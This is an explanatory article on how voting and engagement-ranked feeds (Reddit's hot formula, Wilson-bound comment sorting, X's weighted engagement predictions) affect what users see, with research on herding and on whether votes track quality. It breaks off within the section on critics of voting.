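# Voting, engagement ranking and the quality of online communities

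## How votes and engagement decide what people see

Many online communities let readers decide which posts others see. On Reddit, a collection of topic forums, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers vote posts up or down, and the site moves them accordingly. On X (Twitter until 2023), readers like, share and reply to posts, and software uses those reactions to build a separate feed for each person. These systems can sort far more writing than any staff of editors could read, but people have long disagreed about how they affect quality. Critics say they reward provocative posts over informative ones. Defenders say votes are the best filter available. A third group thinks voting and reaction buttons matter less than who joins a community and who posts most in it.

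The dispute centres on a feedback loop between reactions and visibility. A site combines readers' reactions to a post into a number that sets the post's position. Position determines how many people see the post, and those people supply the next round of reactions, so small early leads can grow. *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* (2019), by the developers of Lemmy, forum software modelled on Reddit, says that votes "tend to snowball". If the site displays the running total, there may also be herding, which means people vote a certain way because they can see earlier votes.

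The *vote score* of a post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes, though some sites give certain voters more weight. *Karma* is the running total of votes a user has received, which sites show publicly and sometimes use to grant powers. *Engagement* includes votes and any other recorded reaction to a post, such as a like, reply, share, click or time spent reading. An *engagement-ranked feed* starts with the posts the site predicts the user is most likely to react to. A *reverse-chronological feed* shows the newest posts first, and experimenters usually use it as their baseline. *Amplification* means showing more of a kind of content than a stated baseline feed would show, so a claim about amplification is incomplete without a baseline.

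### Reddit's "hot" formula

A site that sorted posts by vote score alone would show the same old favourites for ever. Reddit's early solution, which it called "hot", added a bonus for being recent:

$$\text{hot} = \operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot\log_{10}(\max(|s|,1)) + \frac{t}{45000}$$

Here $s$ is the vote score and $t$ is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign is +1 for a positive score, −1 for a negative score and 0 for a score of zero. *Sorting*, documentation by mitodl, an MIT software team that built on Reddit's code, explains that a post needs ten times the net votes to rank equally with a post 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) younger.

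A post that goes up at noon and collects 100 net votes ties with one that goes up at half past midnight that night and has 10. The logarithm of the vote count is 2 for the first post and 1 for the second, but the later post's time term is larger by exactly 1. A post with 1,000 net votes would tie with both if it had gone up 25 hours before the 10-vote post.

The logarithm makes early votes count for much more than late ones. According to a note in the code of Blender, an open-source graphics project that adapted the formula, the first 10 upvotes have the same weight as the next 100 (strictly, the next 90). Going from one net vote to two helps a post as much as being posted about three and three-quarter hours later, while going from 100 to 101 is worth only about three minutes. Lemmy's developers chose a logarithm because of the snowball effect, in which early votes make a post more visible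 and so bring it more votes. Late votes partly reflect that visibility, so it makes sense to discount them. The drawback is that the few people who browse brand-new posts get a large say in what everyone else sees.

The formula doesn't use the current time. A post's score never decays, but newer posts start higher, so the site has to recalculate a score only when somebody votes. In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller started from a model of visitors who return at regular intervals and arrived at nearly the same expression, including the logarithm. Reddit's constants, by that derivation, suit a person who visits every 5.43 hours, which is 12.5 hours divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Miller also thought the formula lacked a term that would help bring highly rated items to the top.

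*An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators* notes that Reddit changed its ranking rule on 12 January 2014. The older code multiplied the time term by the sign of the score, so a new post whose first votes were downvotes fell below nearly everything else. Both versions rank posts with positive scores in the same order.

Reddit stopped publishing its code in 2017, and outsiders now know only roughly how it ranks posts. On r/popular, a default feed open to visitors without an account, the "hot" score probably depends on recency, votes and how quickly comments arrive, and Reddit adds some measures of post and discussion quality. If so, an angry argument under a post can help raise its rank even when the post gains no votes.

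### The Wilson lower bound

Comments under a post raise a different problem, because they mostly arrive within hours of each other and readers want the best ones at the top. Sorting by vote score favours early comments, as a reader pointed out under *New best comment sorting system*, the discussion site LessWrong's announcement that it had adopted Reddit's solution. Sorting by the percentage of upvotes is no better, because a comment with one upvote and no downvotes scores 100 per cent.

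Reddit's remedy, introduced in 2009 under the name "Best", treats the votes so far as a sample. If $n$ people have voted and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of them voted up, the true approval rate lies somewhere in a range around $\hat{p}$, and the range is wide when $n$ is small. Reddit ranks comments by the bottom of that range, using a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

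The constant $z$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $z = 1.96$, the value for a 95 per cent interval, a comment with one upvote out of one vote gets 1 divided by 4.84, or about 0.21, and a comment with 90 upvotes out of 100 gets about 0.83. EFavDB's *Ranking revisited* points out that the bound approaches the plain upvote rate as votes accumulate.

Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic *xkcd*, explained the change on Reddit's blog in a passage that Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reprinted. He gave the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, which the system might place above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. With $z$ at 1.96, the Wilson bounds are 0.62 and 0.54, so the first comment ranks higher. Ranking by vote score would reverse the order, since the scores are 9 and 20. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how to treat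 disagreement, because the Wilson bound favors a comment that nearly all of a few voters liked over one that split a larger group two to one.

Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, first developed the method for a generator of Chuck Norris-style facts, and reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted it. One weakness is that the bound contains no time term, and nothing raises the rank of a comment that nobody has voted on. According to Lemmy's developers, early comments still collect the upvotes, especially in smaller subreddits, while newer comments stay at the bottom. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) also concludes that "Best" leaves the earliest comments on top, the problem Reddit introduced it to prevent.

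That verdict is fair for comments no one has read, because the formula corrects for a small sample and those comments have no sample at all. The formula also assumes that each vote is an independent draw from the readership, which is doubtful when readers choose whether to vote and can see how others voted.

### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

X's main feed, called "For You", does without a common score. For each reader and each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this reader will take each of a list of actions. The site then multiplies every probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

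$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

In March 2023, Twitter published part of its code, along with the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply to which the tweet's author then responded. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, repeated a reading in which a reply equals 27 retweets. The comparison was probably meant for likes, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like.

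*Engagement Weight Calculator* offers a tweet to try the formula on. Leaving out its term for clicks, the sum runs as follows.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Retweet | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.675 |
| Reply that the author answers | 0.01 | 75 | 0.75 |
| "Not interested" | 0.02 | −74 | −1.48 |
| Total | | | 0.145 |

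The reader is four times as likely to like this tweet as to reply to it, yet the possible reply adds nearly seven times as much to the tweet's score. A one-in-fifty chance of annoying the reader cancels about nine tenths of the rest of the score. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed this heavy penalty because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they dislike. The institute also warned that platforms often adjust such weights.

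xAI, the company that now publishes the code, released a version in early 2026. According to its description, xAI's *x algorithm*, a single transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) had replaced every hand-built feature. The final score was still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but the weights were apparently missing, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* observed. After an update in May, Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code still referred to more than sixty named parameters in a file that xAI had left out. xAI did not release working weights until 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The August column below follows the list in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). A dash means that the accounts of that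 release give no separate figure.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Each second spent on the post | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 |
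| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one particular viewer, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post already has. Plenty of people misread the weights. Social Media Today, relaying an article in Business Insider, described replies as worth about five points "per action", and others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1-in-10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 and the report subtracts about 0.023. The size of a weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rarely people take it, so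 readers cannot infer the company's values from the table alone.

Reading time may affect ranking despite its small weight. In 2023, as far as the Knight First Amendment Institute could tell, Twitter did not predict whether a user would linger over a tweet. The institute approved because it thought ranking by such involuntary signals would amplify trashy content that people cannot help staring at. X now gives each predicted second of reading a weight of 0.004. If the score uses the predicted seconds without rescaling them, half a minute of expected reading adds 0.12, slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of a like adds.

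*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, in order, several adjustments made after the sum. Posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones go into a narrow band below all the others. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to about fifteenth place to give it some chance of being seen. When an author has several posts under consideration, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score and must also pass 26 visibility checks that posts from followed accounts skip, so a post with a high score from the formula may still never reach people who do not follow its author.

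X has kept changing the weights. Mick, who reviews each release with the help of an AI model, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Mick also infers that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies and to give them no credit for predicted replies, but the public code is missing a switch needed to confirm that this is live. A 2023 experiment on Twitter's feed therefore tested a different ranking rule from the one X uses now. Even the current weights are not enough to reconstruct a feed, because the probabilities come from a model that X trained on its users' private data.

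### Votes compared with engagement

Upvotes and likes look alike and could play the same part in a weighted sum. The larger difference is in how users express disapproval. A forum with downvotes puts the downvote button next to the upvote button, and a downvote takes one tap and lowers a total that is the same for every reader. Of the twenty actions in X's August list, only four express disapproval, and a user has to open a menu to reach them. The other sixteen record that something happened, so a furious reply and a grateful reply count toward the same term of the formula, as do a link copied in admiration and one copied in mockery.

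Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). Bier said that X had responded by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends. The boost in the published code is smaller. For original posts between people who follow each other, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight 20, or four times the usual.

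A downvote may mean that a comment is false, rude, off topic or merely unwelcome to the majority, and the total does not show which. Votes also come only from people who choose to vote, while reading time and clicks include readers who don't. This is a good reason to use engagement signals, provided one accepts that attention is different from approval. Some designers would rather change what counts as approval, using *bridging-based ranking* to favour posts approved by people who usually disagree. Others would keep the formula and add *friction*, a deliberate delay, prompt or limit that slows posting, sharing or voting.

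### How researchers measure quality

None of the three formulas measures quality directly. To find out whether a ranking raises or lowers quality, a researcher needs a measure of it that is independent of the ranking. Votes cannot serve as that measure, because high-scoring posts would then be good by definition.

Human ratings come closest to what people ordinarily mean by quality. Researchers give raters posts and a scoring guide with criteria such as whether the writer offers reasons, gets the facts right or answers the person they are replying to. The work is slow, so samples stay small. Raters from outside a community can also miss what its members would notice. On a mathematics forum, for example, a correct proof and a subtly broken one look equally impressive to someone who cannot check them. Raters disagree most about borderline posts, and averaging their scores hides the disagreement.

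*Stated preference* is what users say they want to see, rather than what they react to. A researcher might show people posts from their own feeds and ask, for each one, whether they want more like it. This catches posts that people react to but wish they had not seen. It also helps to separate kinds of reactions that a single total would combine. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that Ziv Epstein, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and co-author of a 2026 study of X's feed, stressed to reporters that there are different kinds of engagement. But people may describe the tastes they would like to have instead of the ones they do have. They may also sincerely want false posts that flatter them. And a survey of current users leaves out people the site has already driven away.

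Only software is fast enough to review millions of comments. *Toxicity* is a classifier's estimate of whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, then scores new ones. It mostly picks up tone. It would mark down "Step three divides by zero, you clown, so the proof is worthless" and pass "What a lovely post, thank you so much for sharing!", although only the first tells the author anything. A polite falsehood would also score very well. Classifiers also judge a comment largely without its context, so they may mistake banter between friends for abuse and miss an insult that only insiders understand.

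Many studies of ranking measure something narrower than "quality". *Moral outrage* is anger at a perceived moral wrong, expressed with blame or a call for punishment. *Out-group hostility* means attacks on a rival political or social group. Either can appear in an accurate, well-argued post, so treating a rise in outrage as evidence of worse discussion requires some view about when outrage is deserved. *Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It describes readers rather than posts, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. They may find more hostile posts in a feed without finding any change in the people who read them.

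## The view that votes sort good posts from bad

Defenders of voting argue that people need a filter for what is posted online. Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the journalism site Nieman Lab that "almost everything on the Internet is bad" and that this is why we need Reddit.

An editor could sort the posts on a small site, but a big site has too many for one person to read. In the summer of 2003, readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, posted about 8,000 comments a day. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would have needed 22 hours a day. Lampe and Resnick add in *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) that a lone moderator may hold more power than other members are comfortable with. Voting divides the work among people who are already reading the posts. Each of them judges a few posts, often on subjects they know, and a single vote is supposed to decide very little.

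The case for votes looks stronger when they are compared with the usual alternatives, which ignore whether readers found a post worth their time. A site without votes usually shows the newest posts first, which favours whoever posted last, and someone who posts ten times gets ten places on the page. Many older forums instead move a thread to the top whenever somebody replies, which favours threads with long arguments.

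*Why reddit style voting is actually great*, an essay on The Motte, a forum for arguing about politics and culture, defends votes on different grounds. Its author, a moderator writing as an ordinary user, thinks that votes are accurate and that many people dislike what they learn from them. The author takes the buttons to mean "like" and "dislike", and argues that if the totals are hidden, readers still dislike the comment and the commenter learns this a little later from the replies. The author's own lowest-scoring comments were mostly moderation decisions and defences of positions that are unpopular on the forum, such as open borders. The highest-scoring ones usually offered information or a perspective that other readers might have lacked. The author trusts votes for comparing one person's comments, but not for comparing different people.

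People who can't downvote may also express their disapproval in worse ways. Some will write a short comment that amounts to "I don't like your views", and the essay's author, when outnumbered in an argument, would much rather have the downvote. A reader replied that upvotes help with silence too. Someone who spends an afternoon on a careful reply and gets no answer can't tell whether everybody agreed or nobody read it, and a row of upvotes settles the question. (Whether such feedback improves the next post is another matter.)

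Other members disagreed. One wrote that crowds notice when a comment is unusual but can't tell whether it is unusually good or bad. Another saw some good points in an article questioning mainstream views of climate change, but began to suspect the article was flawed after noticing its downvotes.

The essay makes a fair case that votes show what readers like. But votes sort good posts from bad only if readers also like the good ones and judge each post without copying earlier voters.

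### Agreement among Slashdot's moderators

Lampe and Resnick tested whether a large crowd could agree on what deserved attention. Slashdot gave every comment a score from −1 to +5 and lent users in good standing a few points, each of which could raise or lower a comment's score by one. Other volunteers, called meta-moderators, then judged whether these moderations were fair. Lampe and Resnick analysed two months of logs, covering about 490,000 comments, 294,000 moderations and 1.6 million meta-moderator verdicts.

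The verdicts agreed with the moderators 92 per cent of the time, and more often for upward moderations (94 per cent) than for downward ones (77 per cent). Only about 2 per cent of moderators received mostly unfavourable verdicts. Nearly a third of the 24,069 moderators were readers who posted no comments during the two months. Slashdot's paid staff made 2.4 per cent of the moderations.

Meta-moderators were more likely to agree with moderators because they saw each decision and the reason for it, such as "Insightful" or "Troll", before giving their own opinion, and because they belonged to the same community. Slashdot's users evidently shared a standard, but an outsider might not have accepted it. Lampe and Resnick suggested a stricter test in which a random sample of users would say what score each comment should have, and their answers would be compared with the actual scores.

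Moderators were also slow. Half the comments on a typical story arrived within three hours, but more than 40 per cent of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to get there. Moderators gave points to 59 per cent of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion and to only 7 per cent of those in the last fifth. The gap remained when Lampe and Resnick controlled for length, anonymity and the author's karma, so lower quality probably does not fully explain it. Among comments that were moderated, the median wait was 22 minutes for early ones and 288 minutes for late ones, which suggests that few moderators were still reading late in the discussion.

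Most mistakes were not corrected. When at least two thirds of the meta-moderators called a moderation unfair, it was reversed 34 per cent of the time if it had raised a comment's score and 40 per cent of the time if it had lowered it. Lampe and Resnick call the good comments that stayed at low scores "buried treasures".

### How closely popularity follows quality

Slashdot's logs contain no measure of quality apart from its users' scores. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), created one by building a music website. There 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and could also see how many times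 each song had been downloaded in their own world, where every count started at zero. A song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts served as the measure of its quality. Comparing the eight worlds showed how much the same song's success could vary among similar listeners.

In every world the popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and the unpopular ones a smaller share, than they did among people choosing independently. Which songs became hits also differed from world to world. In the first experiment the researchers placed the songs at random in a grid. In the second they listed them from most to least downloaded, much as a site that ranks by votes would, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

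Salganik and Watts later inverted the popularity ranking of songs for some of the 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray*. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

Real sites might distort popularity less than this. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, examined links on Reddit and on Hacker News, a site for programmers where users can upvote a link but not downvote it. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were seen by equally many people who could not see its current score. Nobody can observe that directly, so Stoddard recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for nearly two weeks in 2014 and fitted a model. It treats the number of votes that article $i$ receives in interval $t$ as a random count whose average is

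$$\exp\left(p_i^t + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}}\cdot\text{age}_i^t + \beta_{\text{score}}\cdot\log S_i^t\right)$$

The term $p_i^t$ is the article's position on the page, and $S_i^t$ is its score at that moment. The remaining term, $q_i$, is the article's own power to attract votes. If two articles of the same age and score each get ten votes in ten minutes, the one lower on the page has the higher estimated quality, because fewer people saw it. Stoddard tested the method on the music data, where the songs' success among independent listeners was known. Using data from only the eight worlds with visible counts, the model closely predicted the songs' relative success among those listeners.

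The table gives the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score. A value of 1 means that both rank the articles in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Where | Correlation of quality with score |
|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 |
| r/videos | 0.63 |
| r/pics | 0.63 |
| r/news | 0.59 |
| Music experiment | 0.57 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 |

Stoddard concluded that popularity follows quality more closely on these sites than it did in the music experiment, although r/worldnews is a slight exception. Few mediocre articles became big hits and few good ones ended with low scores. Popularity followed quality most closely on Hacker News, even though the correlation between quality and estimated views there was only 0.49. Readers seem to have looked at poor articles and not upvoted them.

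The sites probably sort articles slightly less well than these correlations suggest. Quality and score are both calculated from the same votes, so a lucky run of upvotes raises an article on both measures. Stoddard also had to leave out articles that vanished too quickly to measure. Of some 5,000 submissions to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 entered the main ranking, and luck affected even those. Stoddard compared articles that entered it with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. The page they landed on depended on how strong the competition was at that moment. Those on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, against 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

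Quality in this study also means appeal to a particular site's voters, so an article with a misleading headline counts as high-quality if most of r/news would upvote it. The study is good evidence that position and luck don't completely override readers' preferences, but it provides no evidence that those preferences are sound.

### What one random vote does

Comments with high scores attract more votes, but that doesn't prove herding, because good comments would attract votes anyway. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated the effect of earlier votes from the effect of quality by casting the first vote themselves on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The comments in the three groups were equally good on average, so any later difference had to come from the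 vote they had added.

The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it. If one viewer in twenty would normally upvote a comment, a false upvote raises that to about one in fifteen. The advantage accumulated, and these comments' final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. According to MIT News, they were also 30 per cent more likely to end up with a very high rating.

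False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two responses cancelled out. This half of the result gives some support to defenders of votes, since voters corrected one kind of error on their own.

The site listed comments by time, so the false upvote did not move a comment up the page, and people must have been reacting to the number itself. Taylor reports that the false votes drew more people into voting and also changed how some of them voted. This counts more against the crowd-filter view than the music experiment does, at least on one reading of that experiment. Krumme and colleagues, whose reanalysis Stoddard describes, found that download counts changed which songs people tried but not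 how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it. On that reading, popularity directed people's attention without changing their judgement, whereas Muchnik and colleagues found that the false votes changed some of the judgement as well.

Herding appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson, who was not involved in the study, wondered whether subjective or emotional topics are more prone to herding. The results are inconclusive on this point, because business and economics are similar topics but only business showed the effect.

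Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit itself, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program cast random votes on new posts and, separately, on new comments under rising posts. It cast some votes immediately and delayed others by up to an hour. The researchers checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and, according to the paper's breakdown by group, 96,486 comments.

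| Random vote | Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +25% | +11.02% | no significant change in the average |
| Downvote | no lasting effect | −5.15% | −37.4% |

For posts, the gain probably came from visibility, because the "hot" formula gives early votes heavy weight. The lasting benefit was small on average. Final scores were 11 per cent higher, which under that formula raises a post's rank only as much as being submitted 34 minutes later. But a few posts gained far more than the average, and posts that received the random upvote were 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000 than posts that received no random vote.

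The comment results contradict Muchnik and colleagues in both directions, and ranking may explain why. On the site they studied, a comment with a false downvote stayed where it was, so people who thought the vote unfair could see it and respond. Reddit moves such a comment down, and in a long thread a single downvote may push it out of the 200 comments that readers see by default. Whether users correct an unfair vote therefore seems to depend on the comment staying in view. Slashdot's records fit this explanation. Other moderators reversed 57 per cent of unfair downward moderations on comments at +4, but only 25 per cent of those on comments at −1.

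Both experiments are more than a decade old, and the Reddit averages are uncertain because a tiny share of posts gets most of the votes. Several differences in the average became statistically clear only when Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1 per cent of scores. The overlap between approval and visibility is still a problem in newer work. It is a central subject of *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment with random upvotes on Stack Overflow questions, where an upvote both encourages the person who asked and changes who else sees the question.

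Aral told MIT News that sites should keep crowd ratings and design them more carefully. One modest change is to hide the totals for a while, as The Motte does for 24 hours. Tausczik and Cupani explain in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* that Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores since 2013. Hiding the score keeps voters from copying it. But if the site still sorts by the hidden score, the first few voters continue to influence what everyone else reads.

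### Good links that nobody noticed

Gilbert began studying Reddit because his students complained that links they posted got little attention, but the same links succeeded when somebody else posted them later. He found that 52 per cent of the popular links had been overlooked the first time someone submitted them. Olson (2015) points out in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* that the figure comes from r/pics, a picture forum. It may not hold elsewhere.

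If a link fails on Monday and succeeds on Thursday, its content doesn't explain the difference. The second poster may have chosen a better hour, subreddit or title. Gilbert thought that any effect of titles was probably subtle, since most of the new titles reused a majority of the words in the original. Otherwise the difference depends largely on who happened to be looking at new posts at the time. Browsing them is dull work that benefits everybody else, so people tend to leave it to others. Weninger told Sieff (2017), in *Your (social media) votes matter*, that most people on Reddit don't vote at all, which makes those who do "the content editors".

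Olson counted every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52 per cent never rose above their starting score of 1. The match with Gilbert's number is a coincidence, because Olson counted all posts and Gilbert counted only links that eventually did well. Many of Olson's posts no doubt deserved their low scores, and some had received downvotes, so calling them "ignored" is a little strong. Still, the proportion had stayed near half for several years while Reddit grew. Olson's explanation is that new users bring posts as well as votes, so growth alone won't give each post more attention.

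Some overlooked posts succeed when people repost them. Stoddard traced 61,110 YouTube videos that people submitted to r/videos in 2012. Among those that became popular on Reddit and had more than a million views on YouTube, 59 per cent succeeded on their first submission and the rest had to be reposted at least once. People submitted videos with over a million views 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos, so videos that were already famous elsewhere got several chances. An original essay by an unknown writer usually gets only one, and hardly anyone resubmits a stranger's comment. Gilbert's method can't count good posts that were overlooked and never resubmitted, because it starts from links that somebody posted again.

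### Whether votes promote bad posts

Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, was not very worried by Gilbert's figure. He told Nieman Lab that Reddit exists for readers, who still get to see a link even if it catches on only at the third attempt. Of big stories, he said, "The truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Defenders can argue more generally that readers with limited time suffer more when a filter promotes bad posts than when it misses good ones, because someone who opens a page of good links loses little by missing a dozen others just as good.

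The evidence supports much of this. The worst songs rarely became hits in any of the eight worlds, mediocre articles seldom reached the top of Stoddard's rankings, and Slashdot's meta-moderators accepted 94 per cent of upward moderations. Martin's confidence about remarkable posts is harder to justify. Stoddard imagined asking many people to rate every music video on YouTube, and thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that a video hardly anyone had seen would be rated highest.

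Herding also weakens the reply for posts of middling quality. Glenski and Weninger chose posts without regard to content, so their upvotes must have helped some ordinary posts towards a score of 2,000. Such posts were unlikely to score that high with or without help, and nobody rated their quality. Voting probably filters out most of what a community dislikes, then selects rather haphazardly from what it finds acceptable.

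In all of these studies, the voters define what is bad. Research since 2020 has compared votes with measures that don't depend on them, and the results are mixed. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) scored Reddit comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness. In some subreddits, comments that scored well on the combined measure were five times as likely to be highly upvoted. This suggests that votes in those subreddits don't reward nastiness, though the measure, like a toxicity classifier, mostly measures tone.

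*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that voting clearly failed to sort good comments from bad in Reddit's mental-health support forums. Comments posted in the first half hour were worse on all eight measures of quality than those posted in the next half hour, yet the earlier a comment appeared, the more upvotes it tended to get. Early comments are available for longer and would collect more votes by chance, so the researchers simulated readers who arrived at a steady rate and voted at random. The real votes favoured early comments even more than the simulated ones did. Only about 4 per cent of comments arrived in the first half hour, but their extra votes can keep them above better advice that came later.

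Accuracy is even harder for a crowd to judge. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) notes that some moderators of forums such as r/AskHistorians, where people ask historians questions, don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality. These moderators don't deny that upvotes show what the community likes.

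## The view that votes reward whatever provokes people to vote

Critics of voting doubt that upvotes even show what a community likes. A vote score reflects only the opinions of the people who voted, and critics think that quality has little to do with who votes. A post that irritates or amuses a tenth of its readers into voting may get more votes than one that satisfies nearly everyone but prompts few of them to vote.

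### From reading a post to voting on it

The argument starts with turnout. On Reddit, as Weninger said, most people don't vote at all. Suppose $N$ people see a post, a fraction $t$ of them vote, and a fraction $p$ of the votes are upvotes. The vote score is then

$$s = N \cdot t \cdot (2p - 1)$$

If twice as many people vote on a post and the share of upvotes stays the same, its score doubles. Anything that gets more people to vote therefore raises the score of a post that most voters like, and critics point to several things that do this without making the post better.

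Strong feeling is one thing that provokes people to vote. Voting takes little effort but gains the voter nothing, so a mildly pleased reader has hardly any reason to bother, while an angry or delighted reader can use the button as the quickest way to take a side. Researchers have studied how much this matters mostly through the emotional wording of posts.

Votes also favour posts that are easy to judge. Someone may need twenty minutes to read a long argument and still not know whether it is right, but can agree with a familiar slogan in a second. Paul Graham, the investor who started Hacker News, gave similar examples in a 2009 essay on what running the site had taught him. Deciding whether a new theorem deserves an upvote takes some work. An amusing cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people upvote it without reading it. Graham called his conclusion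 the Fluff Principle: on a news site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody prevents it.

Graham's remedy was editing. Hacker News banned the most common kinds of fluff as off topic, and its editors sometimes removed empty rants or reworded titles that in effect asked people to vote for a cause. His evidence was his own experience of the site. Stoddard's favourable results for Hacker News don't count against Graham's view, because a link that people upvote without reading would also get a high estimate of quality.

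Rules that favour new posts also help posts that people can judge quickly, though less directly than critics sometimes suggest. Suppose two posts go up together, and readers vote on the first at once but take an hour to vote on the second. Reddit's "hot" formula doesn't depend on when votes arrive, so the two posts will rank equally if they end up with the same votes. But being an hour newer raises a post's rank as much as having about 20 per cent more net votes. The second post therefore spends its first hour near the bottom of the page, below newer posts, where few people see it and it is unlikely to gather as many votes as the first.

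Finally, some topics have more potential voters than others. Perhaps fifty readers in a thousand feel able to judge a post about the statistics of drug trials, while all thousand have a view on the site's new font. A site could remove every angry post and still have this problem.

### Two posts and three ways of counting

In an invented example, a thoughtful post and a provocative post each get 1,000 viewers. The thoughtful post receives 27 upvotes and 3 downvotes, and the provocative one receives 65 upvotes and 35 downvotes.

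| Way of counting | Thoughtful post | Provocative post | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote score | 24 | 30 | Provocative |
| Total reactions | 30 | 100 | Provocative |
| Wilson lower bound ($z = 1.96$) | 0.74 | 0.55 | Thoughtful |

The provocative post has the higher vote score, although fewer than two thirds of its voters approved of it, compared with nine tenths for the thoughtful post. It leads because 10 per cent of its viewers voted, compared with 3 per cent for the thoughtful post. If its turnout had been 8 per cent with the same split of opinion, it would have had 52 upvotes and 28 downvotes, and the two posts would have tied. The lead is small, equivalent under Reddit's "hot" formula to being posted about 73 minutes later. It would be much larger on a site that ranked posts by total reactions, because the provocative post's 35 downvotes would count in its favour.

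The same people cast the same votes in every row of the table, so the outcome depends on the counting rule as well as on the voters. The claim that votes reward provocation is therefore incomplete without an account of how the site counts them.

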